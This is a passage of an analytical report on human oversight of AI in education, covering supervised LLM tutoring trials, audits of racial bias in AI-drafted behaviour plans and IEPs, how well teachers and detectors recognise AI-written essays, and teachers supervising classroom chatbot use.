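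A trial could separate these possibilities by sending a random share of LearnLM's drafts unedited, with a tutor watching and stepping in if a message was unsafe. Independent teachers could also compare the original and edited messages without knowing which was which, though that would measure the teachers' opinions rather than students' learning.

In a generally admiring review, *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, the assessment company No More Marking points out that the supervisors removed the errors they found, so the learning results don't show what effect those errors would have had. It estimates that a student who exchanged 50 messages a lesson with such a tutor, in five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would see about 12 errors a year. This estimate is a minimum because the 0.14% error rate it uses is also a minimum.

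### Better working conditions than a classroom

The supervisors worked under conditions that few classroom teachers have. They were on call to tutor while the students' own teachers ran the lessons. All had taught for at least three years, and most for more than ten. They had access to each question and its explanation, and the messages they checked were short. Their subject also made checking easier, because most questions had one right answer. The researchers say the results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, which depend more on interpretation.

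By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, these tutors had causal power and much of the knowledge they needed. Their intentions probably fitted the task too, since they took final responsibility for every message. Their self-control is harder to judge. Tutors' average rating of their comfort with AI rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 during the trial, and one said she was disappointed when she got a chat without AI suggestions. This could reflect well-founded trust or the beginning of automation bias. The researchers published only one approval rate for the whole trial, so we can't tell whether tutors edited less over time.

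Less experienced staff might benefit more from the AI but be worse at checking it. Stanford SCALE describes a separate trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers a human tutor three suggested replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Among 1,000 US primary pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points for pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. These tutors had the most to learn from the suggestions, but they may not have been able to recognise a bad one. Eedi's trial can't show how less experienced staff would do, because all its supervisors were experienced.

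### How many chats one tutor can approve

The researchers argue that supervision could let each tutor help more students. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once, and the researchers noticed that tutors seemed comfortable with more work when supervising. But the trial couldn't properly measure how many more students each tutor could help, because tutors switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour.

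Afterwards, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors worked as usual and six others played students. The pretend students opened a new chat every minute until the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left someone waiting for more than a minute. Tutors writing their own messages reached an average of 2.3 chats at once, and tutors supervising LearnLM reached 3.5. However, supervised chats took longer, averaging 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9. Together, these figures imply an increase of about 16%, from 35.4 chats an hour without LearnLM to 41.2 with it.

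The simulation measured how many chats tutors had open when they became overwhelmed, but not how well they checked them. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If each turn needed a draft, a tutor with 3.5 chats would have about 11 seconds to read the student's reply, judge the draft and fix it. At that ratio, a class of 26 students chatting at once would need seven or eight supervisors.

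The same exercise shows why a company would want to stop approving every message. A supervised chat cost an estimated 86 pence, compared with just under £1 for a human tutor alone. Of the 86 pence, less than half a penny was for LearnLM and the rest was for the tutor's time. Even a free AI model would hardly reduce the cost as long as a person must approve each message. In The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, Groot said that Eedi had about 25 tutors and would need "an army of tutors" to give students broader access.

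### The second trial and what comes after approval

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026, with 1,525 students in ten UK secondary schools. A human tutor still reviewed, edited or rejected every AI message. Each student stayed in one of four groups throughout:

- Eedi's usual exercises and videos
- a human tutor alone
- a supervised AI tutor that knew the question and the likely misconception
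- a supervised AI tutor that also knew the student's earlier results and misconceptions

The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a separate standardised test taken before and after the trial. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's registration, prioritises the comparison between the two AI groups. This design should show whether the benefits last and whether background information about a student helps the AI. The trial has no unsupervised AI group, so it again can't measure the value of approving the AI's messages.

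Barton expected results by September 2026. The registration, last updated in April, contains no results. In *Newsletters*, Barton lists a November instalment with Groot on "the good, the bad and the ugly of testing an AI tutor", which may discuss what happened.

According to Barton, Eedi already envisages moving from a human in the loop, who checks every message, to a "human-on-the-loop", a moderator who gets an alert when a chat goes off track. In this report's terms, that would replace prior review with live supervision. The change is not complete, since Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) promises human-in-the-loop supervision in a planned trial with at least 500 students in two US school districts. But *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial of Eedi in 28 UK schools, with a planned 15,000 pupils, in which the AI tutor starts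 a conversation after a wrong answer and a live human tutor joins if the student asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages.

Unlike the tutors in the first trial, who approved every message, a moderator who relies on alerts would need software to flag problems. The software might detect a bored student from short or slow replies, and so catch some of the pacing problems that tutors fixed most often. It would have more trouble detecting the known errors, four of which were a wrong number or word in an otherwise normal conversation. If LearnLM had told the student that they had said 2 when they had said 3, the moderator might have found out only if the student objected.

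## Racial bias in AI-written behaviour plans

The tutor who corrected LearnLM's wrong common factor could see the mistake on the screen, but some errors show up only when outputs are compared. If an AI tool suggests gentler treatment for students with one kind of name than for students with another, each suggestion may look sensible to a teacher who is reviewing one student's behaviour plan and has no others to compare it with.

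The best-known example is Common Sense Media's (2025) risk assessment of four "AI teacher assistants", products that draft lesson plans, letters and other paperwork. The US non-profit, which reviews technology for families and schools, rated the products a moderate risk overall but advised schools not to use them for behaviour plans.

### The same student under different names

A behaviour intervention plan sets out how staff will respond when a student is disruptive or aggressive, and how they will encourage better behaviour. Two of the products, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, had a tool that drafted suggestions for these plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes how the researchers tested them using the same prompt, about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names that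 Americans tend to associate with white people ("white-coded" names) and 50 times with Black-coded names, half of them male and half female.

Overall, the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive and those for white-coded names more supportive. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, along with consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Coffey (2025) adds in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* that Black-coded names got shorter and less helpful answers.

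A teacher could defend most of these suggestions, since responding immediately to aggression is ordinary advice. In Prothero's *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says he thought the plans for Black-coded names were "pretty good" when he read them individually. He noticed how they differed from the plans for white-coded names only when he compared the two full sets.

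A teacher reading Lakeesha's plan may have the power to rewrite it, enough time to read it closely and the intention to be fair. But she lacks epistemic access, one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, because she can't see the plan that the same tool would have written for Annie.

### How many plans it takes

Suppose that a tool uses harsh wording in 30% of its plans for one group of students and 50% for another. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap (its significance level). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average, the number of plans needed for each group is approximately

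*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For shares of 30% and 50%, this gives 93 plans per group, or 186 in total. Halving the gap between the shares roughly quadruples the number of plans needed.

| Harsh wording, first group | Harsh wording, second group | Plans needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
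| 30% | 35% | 1,377 |

A teacher who wrote four behaviour plans a year, two for each group, would take more than 46 years to reach 93 per group. Even then, she couldn't tell whether the plans differed because of the students' race or their behaviour. Auditors avoid this problem by inventing one student and changing only the name.

The teacher could try the same test on a small scale by running her prompt again with a different name. But the wording of AI-written plans varies from one run to the next. With the 30% and 50% shares, a pair of plans would differ in harshness half the time, and in 15% of pairs the harsher plan would go to the group that the tool usually treats more gently. If the tool had no bias and used harsh wording in 40% of all plans, a pair would still differ 48% of the time, so she would see a difference almost as often with a fair tool as with a biased one.

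Hardy (2026) gives an example of such a pair in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*. In May 2024, Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark a third-grader's story twice, changing only the student's race in the prompt. The "White" student got 1 out of 2 and the "Black" student got 0. One pair can't show whether race or chance caused the difference.

### A result the companies could not reproduce

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the audit's findings. Google nevertheless turned off the Classroom shortcut labelled "Generate behavior intervention strategies" while it did more testing. It confirmed this after Chalkbeat asked about the audit. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells users not to enter students' names. The audit therefore used the tool in a way the company forbids. This is a reasonable defence of the tool as designed, but a teacher in a hurry may well type in a name.

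The disagreement is hard to settle from the published evidence. The press release and Common Sense Media's online summary, *AI Teacher Assistants*, do not give the number of plans with each feature or explain how the researchers classified the wording. The classification matters because someone had to decide whether "immediate" is harsher than "non-escalating", and knowing that a plan is for Lakeesha may change how a person reads it. The companies' quoted statements also leave out how many plans the companies generated and which names they used.

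Chance alone could explain a failure to replicate the audit's finding. With 50 plans per group, an exact repeat would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30% and 50%.

The choice of names may also affect an audit's results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two studies from outside education. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so even the direction of a bias could depend on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran used job, loan and medical cases that differed only by name, and found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. The audit is therefore better treated as a warning about these tools than as a measurement of their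 bias.

### Stronger tests of stated identity

Researchers have found clearer differences when they tell the AI a student's race outright. Khan Academy's AI product, Khanmigo, includes an assistant that drafts individualized education programs (IEPs), the legally binding plans that US schools write for children in special education. Hardy tested it in July 2024 with an invented student who was struggling in a third-grade mathematics class and was good at sports. Hardy typed the student's race into the box meant for a disability, and added blank spaces to the prompt to make the tool produce different versions. After removing duplicates and plans for the wrong grade, Hardy coded 69 plans by hand.

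| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Training for school staff | 68% | 57% | 86% |

Of the 16 recommendations that varied between plans, 11 differed significantly by race, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The prompt was deliberately poor, and few teachers would enter a student's race as a disability, so these figures don't show how often the tool treated real students differently. But they do include errors that a teacher couldn't catch by reading a single plan. A special education teacher could cross out staff training, because it doesn't belong in a child's IEP. She would have no reason to object to behaviour goals in one Black student's plan, because she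 wouldn't know that the tool suggested them for only a quarter of white students.

The best controlled study of AI feedback on writing found a bias that could be mistaken for kindness. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. The essay stayed the same while the prompt described its author as, for example, Black, White, female or an English language learner. The researchers then looked for words that appeared significantly more often under one description than another.

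When the prompt said the student was Black, the comments contained more words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer such as "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar". Students described as Hispanic got more advice about formal English and more references to family. Comments for students described as White focused on evidence and argument structure. The 20 words most typical of feedback to students described as Black made up about 1.0% of the relevant words when the prompt gave no identity, and 2.9% when it said the student was Black. The method itself produces some of that increase, because Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words from the same feedback in which they counted them.

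A teacher looking out for harsh treatment, like the harsh marks in the Greek experiment, would probably approve of a comment that called a student's story powerful. The harm, if there is any, is that the student gets less criticism to learn from. The study didn't measure learning, and its newest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. It also tested how much feedback was needed to see the pattern, and the themes became stable at about 300 essays per description.

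Newer tests suggest that the problem extends beyond these models and tasks, though none settles the dispute over the audit. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found bias in all six models it tested. For example, the models suggested less ambitious plans after high school for low-income students, but treated students who would be the first in their families to attend college slightly better than average. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a January evaluation of Gemini's school version, found that Gemini would still draft IEPs and notices removing students from school when it lacked the necessary context. The assessment's fairness findings concern stereotyped images and lesson materials, some of which a teacher can notice by reading one worksheet, such as a set of fraction problems with an "African context" that all took place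 in villages.

### Who could catch it

Vendors are in the best position to run large tests. MagicSchool says that it evaluates its models daily, including for bias. When an outside study used 100 prompts to check the reading level of one of its tools, the company responded with about 12,000 evaluations of nine tools. It argued that it could judge a system's performance only by comparing repeated runs of the same prompt. Torney makes the same point about bias. Yet in its on-screen reminders, the company tells teachers to review content for bias, and a teacher with one plan has no repeated runs to compare. MagicSchool gives no results in its description of the daily testing, and a vendor has an obvious reason not to publish bad ones.

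A school district could run a smaller test itself. At five minutes a plan, coding 186 plans would take 15.5 hours, or about two working days. For the result to be credible, the district would need to choose the names and coding rules in advance and hide the names from the coders. It would also have to repeat the test, because MagicSchool says it can switch between AI models, and a result for one model may not hold for the next. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, wants districts to refuse contracts for any AI tool that hasn't passed a bias test. That would give vendors a reason to cooperate with outside auditors, who are more independent but can usually see only what a customer sees.

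US districts can expect less federal help with racial bias in AI-written behaviour plans. In early December 2026, the Education Department withdrew more than 100 guidance documents, including one on AI bias in schools, according to Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026).

A teacher can do more to prevent this kind of bias than to detect it. She can leave the student's name, race and any other detail irrelevant to the task out of the prompt. As Education Week explains, an AI system treats everything in its prompt as relevant, so it won't disregard a Spanish-sounding name the way a teacher can. In the Stanford study of essay feedback, names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than a stated identity. But leaving out the name may not be enough if the tool is connected to the school's student records, or if the model infers a student's background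 from their writing. The teacher also can't tell whether the precaution worked.

She can also hold every plan to the same written standard. It might require each plan to say how staff will respond to aggression, which behaviour they will reward and what extra teaching the student will get. This would have exposed the gaps in Kareem's plan even if no one suspected bias, though it would not catch a difference in tone. *How a School Uses AI to Address Student Behavior Problems* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Wisconsin school district where staff use a custom version of Gemini that matches its suggestions to the district's own guide to behaviour support. A shared guide like this could supply the standard.

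The surest precaution is to follow Common Sense Media's advice and not use AI for behaviour plans or IEPs at all. Schools would then forgo the large time savings that Peetz Stephens (2026) reports in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*. Plans written without AI can also be unfair. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism, much as the models did. To find out whether AI makes plans more or less fair, researchers would have to give teachers the same invented student under different names and compare the plans they write with and without AI. One of the Greek team's registered trials would do this for grading, but not for behaviour plans.

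## Recognising student work written by AI

In the cases so far, the teacher knew that the text came from an AI. When a student hands in an AI-written essay as their own, which is the most common form of misuse, the teacher has to work out who wrote it. Whether using AI counts as misuse also depends on the school's rules, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that many schools were still deciding whether and how students may use it for coursework.

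### Two early tests

*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with essays from an early version of ChatGPT. In the first, 89 trainee teachers at a German university each read four essays in English, two by upper-secondary students and two by ChatGPT. The trainees knew that half were AI-written. They recognised 45.1% of the AI essays and wrongly attributed 46.3% of the student essays to AI, which is no better than guessing.

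The second experiment tested 200 teachers with more experience, mostly from the UK and North America, who knew only that some of the essays came from an AI. They recognised 37.8% of the AI essays and wrongly suspected 27.0% of the student ones. They recognised the better-written AI essay more often, 64.5% of the time, but also wrongly suspected 37.0% of the better student essays. Average confidence in these judgments was about 77% among the trainees and about 80% among the experienced teachers. Fleckenstein and colleagues used the same two ChatGPT essays throughout, so the results may partly reflect quirks of those two texts.

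For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 sets of exam answers written by GPT-4 to five psychology modules at the University of Reading in summer 2023. They used invented student accounts and didn't tell the markers. The markers flagged four of the 63 sets and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI's grades averaged just over five percentage points higher than those of real students.

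The markers were reading anonymous scripts and only the suspicions they reported counted, so a marker who had doubts but thought the case too weak to pursue would appear as a miss. This makes the test more realistic than an experiment that asks teachers to guess. But the test provides no false-alarm rate, because Scarfe and colleagues couldn't know which of the real students had also used AI.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

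Later research has not found much improvement. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026 on whether people can tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones, and found that accuracy was mostly near chance. In one of the studies, 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of a 17-year-old and were right 49.9% of the time. In another, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

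The review may slightly understate how well readers recognise AI-written text, because Ramos based each study's margin of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method their results don't count as clearly better than chance.

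*DEDICAITE* tested 295 university teachers on one academic text each. They recognised 58% of the texts by GPT-4 and 72% of those by students. Detailed guidance on linguistic signs of AI made no significant difference overall, but it helped teachers outside the humanities, who were right 75% of the time with it and 59% without.

The signs a teacher might look for can also be missing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put much more AI-generated text into their essays, but the length, readability and range of vocabulary barely changed. Research on teachers also lags behind the technology. GPT-4 was already old when students began using this year's models, so nobody has good figures for how well teachers recognise writing from the newer models.

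### Does using AI help a teacher spot it?

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used LLMs for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected 51.7% of the human ones. The five who often used LLMs for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly suspected about 4%, and their majority vote was right on all 60. The weaker readers tended to treat fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, which could lead them to wrongly suspect a student who had worked on both.

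Using chatbots more may not be enough to teach teachers to recognise AI-written student work. After one of their first recruits detected AI text almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues looked for four more people with a similar background. All four also did well, which supports the link with experience, but five people are a small sample, and one of them caught only 16.7% of articles by a newer model. Teachers who use chatbots may also not get the same kind of experience. A teacher who has a chatbot write quizzes sees plenty of AI text, but little of it resembles an essay by a 15-year-old.

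The only direct test of teachers is discouraging, though it is weak evidence. Waltzer et al. (2023) asked 69 high school teachers which of two essays ChatGPT had written. The teachers were right 70% of the time, and those with more experience of ChatGPT did no better. In 2023, however, hardly anyone had more than a few months' experience with it.

Time is a more certain obstacle. The freelancers earned $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so each article took them four to eight minutes, including a written explanation. At that pace, a teacher would need 10 to 20 hours to judge 150 essays.

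Practice with feedback may work better than experience alone. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. A researcher interviewed in WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?* also reports that training substantially improves accuracy.

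In their ordinary work, teachers seldom find out whether they judged correctly that an essay was written by a student or by AI. If a teacher lets an AI-written essay pass, nobody tells her, and if she accuses a student who denies it, she may never learn who was right. A school could provide this feedback by asking teachers to judge a mix of student essays from before 2022 and AI essays on the same questions, then telling them which were which.

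A teacher has one advantage over the people in these experiments: she knows her students. No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* acknowledges that its test used essays from other schools, and that a teacher may well notice when her own student's style or standard changes dramatically. This is plausible, but knowing her students could also make her unfair, because she might doubt a weak student's best essay and trust an AI-written one from a strong student.

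### What detection software adds

Many teachers use AI detectors alongside or instead of their own judgment. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) cites a national poll in which more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector in the previous school year. A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages by four LLMs. On medium and long texts, the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most about 1% of human passages and missed at most 5% of AI ones. The fourth detector, which was open-source, wrongly flagged more than half of the human passages of those lengths, so a teacher who picks a free tool at random may get a very bad one. The results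 probably overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy somewhat, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold on the same texts they used to test it.

The research group Epoch AI ran a newer test of detector versions from June 2026, using passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table covers human writing and AI writing produced in response to simple requests.

| Detector | False alarms, out of 495 human passages | Misses, out of 297 AI passages |
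|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 |

On texts like these, software is far better than teachers at recognising AI writing. But established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote the human passages, and neither study included school essays. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, which suggests that a detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for one kind of writing.

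Students writing in a second language may be the most likely to have their own work mistaken for AI writing. Masaryk University's *Why don't AI detectors work?* cites research in which detectors gave higher AI scores to non-native English speakers, but NPR describes the research on this as limited and contradictory. Zi Shi, an Ohio student whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that his limited vocabulary makes him repeat words, which can make his writing look like AI. GPTZero flagged one of his English assignments. He said he wrote it himself and used Grammarly, a writing tool that includes AI, only to clean it up.

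His case also shows why a correct flag may not mean misuse. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of 81 essays on Turnitin, a detector that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays, but it often overstated the AI share when the true figure was between 15% and 40%, and understated it when the true figure was above 70%. A teacher who allows help with grammar but not with whole paragraphs therefore can't rely on the score to tell the two apart.

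### Thirty AI essays among 150

Suppose a teacher collects 150 essays, 30 of them written by AI, and correctly flags 70% of the AI essays but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. She flags 21 AI essays and six honest ones, so more than one in five of the 27 students she suspects are innocent, even though 95% of honest students passed the check. She misses nine AI essays.

The next table repeats the calculation with rates from the studies above. Because the studies used different texts, it is only a rough comparison.

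| Checker | AI essays caught, out of 30 | Innocent students flagged, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 21 | 6 |
| Experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 11 | 32 |
| Frequent LLM users (Russell and colleagues) | 28 | 5 |
| Originality.ai (Epoch AI) | 30 | 5 |

Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate also shows how strong a flag is. Before any check, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 30 to 120, or 1 to 4. In the example, a flag multiplies those odds by 70/5, or 14, which makes them 14 to 4 (the same as 21 to 6). An experienced teacher's suspicion multiplies the original odds by only 1.4, so a student she suspects is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

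If only three of the 150 essays were AI-written, the checker in the example would flag about two of them and seven innocent students.

Lower false-alarm rates reduce the problem but don't remove it. Turnitin told Times Higher Education that it accepts missing some AI text to keep false alarms under 1%. At exactly 1%, a teacher who collected 120 honest pieces of work every week would see about 42 wrongly flagged over a 35-week school year. A writing style that triggers the software once will probably do so again, so the same students might be flagged repeatedly, and a second flag is then much weaker evidence than it appears.

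### From a score to an accusation

Detector companies tell schools not to rely on a score alone. Turnitin says its score shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student, and GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told NPR that his product is not "the final smoking gun". In effect, they expect the teacher to catch the false alarms. But a teacher who only rereads the essay adds very little, and the score may already have influenced her.

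Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, measured how AI-detection reports influence teachers' grading. They gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with a made-up detection report. When the report put the AI content at 7%, the paper's average grade was 73.3 out of 100. When it put the AI content at 87%, the average was 60.6, or 51.6 if the report also highlighted four sentences in red.

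Some teachers may have lowered the mark deliberately because they didn't want to reward work they thought the student hadn't done. But ratings of the essay's logical structure also fell, from 4.49 out of 7 with the mildest report to 2.89 with the harshest, even though the logic doesn't depend on who wrote the essay. The experiment can't separate automation bias from anchoring because no group heard that a colleague, rather than a detector, suspected AI. Only 16 of the teachers had used a detector before, and regular users might react less strongly. Still, a teacher can easily avoid being influenced by the report by marking the essay before opening it.

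In September 2025, a teacher sent Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school, a screenshot from an AI detector. It gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. Ostovitz replied through the school's online platform that she had not, and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not answer, and lowered her grade based on the score. When her mother met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen the message. Her mother said that after the meeting the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. NPR does not report whether the teacher later raised the grade.

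A probability of 30.76% means that the software rated the work as more likely to be human than AI. The teacher may have read it as the share of the text written by AI, which is what Turnitin's percentages represent. The district didn't pay for the detector and said that it advises staff not to rely on such tools. A person had reviewed the output, as the companies recommend, but correcting the mistake took about two months and a parent's intervention. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

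John Grady, a literature teacher in Ohio, uses a score more carefully. He runs every essay through GPTZero, and if the result is above 50%, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent on it and how much they changed. If there was little of either, he asks the student about it. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, and they then rewrite the work for less credit. His estimate doesn't measure how often he is right, because he can't count the students who used AI but deny it. But the revision history and the conversation give him evidence beyond the text itself.

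### Overseeing the writing

A teacher can collect that kind of evidence from every student, whether or not software has flagged their work. She can look at drafts, ask students about their essays or have them write in front of her. The table shows roughly how much time this would take for 150 students, assuming two minutes to look through a draft history and five minutes for a conversation.

| Check | Teacher's time |
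|---|---|
| Draft histories of 27 flagged students | 54 minutes |
| Draft histories of all 150 | 5 hours |
| Conversations with 27 flagged students | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Conversations with all 150 | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| Supervised writing | One lesson per class |

Draft histories take little effort to collect, but students have to know about them in advance. Education Week's *AI Can Mimic Students’ Writing Styles* (2023) describes DraftBack, a tool that shows how a student outlined and revised an essay. The student must install it before starting. The article also raises the question of whether a teacher should see a student's whole drafting process, including false starts. None of the studies here measured how often teachers judge such records correctly.

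Oral questions can show that a student is able to explain and defend the argument, which is useful to know even if the teacher never finds out who wrote the sentences. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend oral examinations alongside written work for this reason, though they did not test them. A shy student may do badly in a conversation about an essay they wrote themselves, so a poor answer shouldn't be treated as proof of AI use. To save time, the teacher could talk to 15 randomly chosen students each time, which would take 75 minutes. Choosing at random also lets the teacher invite students to talk without accusing them.

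Supervised writing has the best evidence behind it. In the experiment that found AI text in students' essays, the traces disappeared a week later, when the same students wrote without AI access. The teacher only has to check that nobody is using a chatbot, which doesn't require recognising AI prose. Supervised writing adds no evening work, but it takes up lesson time. A class that meets five times a week and writes under supervision once every four weeks gives up 5% of its lessons.

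Scarfe and colleagues call supervised exams an easy way to tackle AI misconduct, but note that they don't address coursework and that take-home exams can be fairer to students with mental health conditions or responsibilities outside their studies. A student also can't research and revise a long essay in 50 minutes. For longer projects, a teacher could have students write the opening in class, then discuss it with each of them before they continue. At five minutes each, the discussions would again take 12.5 hours for 150 students, but she would spend that time talking with them about their arguments, which many teachers would like to do anyway.

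## Supervising a class in which every student uses a chatbot

When students use a chatbot in a lesson, the teacher may have to follow 26 private conversations while she teaches, which supervised writing doesn't require. The tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* could concentrate on the AI's messages because other people ran the lessons, but a classroom teacher has to do both.

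### How a teacher lost sight of struggling students

*When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when 157 eighth-graders at a South Korean middle school used a chatbot called WriteAid in their English lessons. The students were in six classes, with an average of 26 in each. In 2024 they used WriteAid for two writing tasks, which took about six weeks in all. One task was to write 100 words introducing interesting places in their town.

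Most of the students were beginners who struggled to write a full sentence in English. They could type a mixture of Korean and English, and WriteAid would help them build a sentence, explain a word or a grammar rule, or check their grammar. The researchers designed it with a teacher at the school. The teacher wanted students to try things for themselves, so the researchers instructed the LLM to guide students step by step without giving direct answers.

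WriteAid saved the teacher some work. Students had previously asked about spelling and articles one at a time, and the teacher could now send them to the chatbot. The teacher reported having more time to walk round and check on progress, but students in difficulty became harder to spot, for two reasons.

Quiet students took their questions to the chatbot. In every lesson the researchers observed, four or five of the 26 students took up most of the teacher's attention. The teacher said that "students who asked few questions before have been asking even fewer". Before WriteAid, the teacher had listened for recurring questions and stopped the class for a short explanation when several students were stuck on the same point, but many of those questions now went to the chatbot.

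WriteAid also made weak writers' work look better. In the autumn task, 86.2% of the sentences that low-performing students built with it were grammatical. When students wrote about the same topic without help two or three weeks later, the low-performing group correctly reproduced only 14.0% of their WriteAid sentences, compared with 37.8% for the middle group and 65.8% for the high-performing group. The comparison between groups is partly circular because Myung and colleagues sorted students by their scores on that unaided essay. A student could also have written a different, equally good sentence. But a teacher who read only the classwork would have seen mostly correct English from students who could not yet produce it alone.

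Myung and colleagues read the chat messages of 15 students and counted expressions of confusion or annoyance, such as "I don't get it. You do it." These came up about three times as often in the middle and low groups as in the high group, mostly in the second half of the conversation.

The evidence comes from three observed lessons at one school and an interview with the teacher. The study had no comparison classes without WriteAid, so the claim that quiet students asked fewer questions than before rests largely on the teacher's memory. WriteAid's models are also old now. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could make weak students even harder for the teacher to notice, because it would answer more of their questions and improve more of their sentences.

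### Reading 2,900 exchanges

The teacher could in principle have found the struggling students by reading the chats. The 133 students who agreed to share their data had 14,863 exchanges with WriteAid, each a student's message and a reply. That is about 112 per student, or about 2,900 for a class of 26.

The two tasks took about ten lessons of 45 minutes, so a class produced roughly 290 exchanges per lesson, or more than six a minute. A teacher who spent ten seconds on each exchange would need 48 minutes to read one lesson's worth, slightly longer than the lesson. Reading the exchanges from all six classes and both tasks would take about 48 hours.

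Reading a sample is more realistic. Reading three students' chats after each lesson would take the teacher five or six minutes, and she would get to everyone in about nine lessons. She would learn more by starting with students who hadn't spoken to her recently, because she already knows something about the four or five who ask the most questions. She would still miss many problems on the day they arose.

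### Better practice, worse exam results

A chatbot's help can hide weaknesses other than poor grammar. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports an experiment on whether students who practised mathematics with AI learned more. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023.

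Each of four 90-minute sessions began with a teacher reviewing a topic. The students then worked through practice problems and finally sat an exam without laptops or books. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice:

- textbooks and notes only
- GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT
- GPT Tutor, the same chatbot with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer, plus correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers

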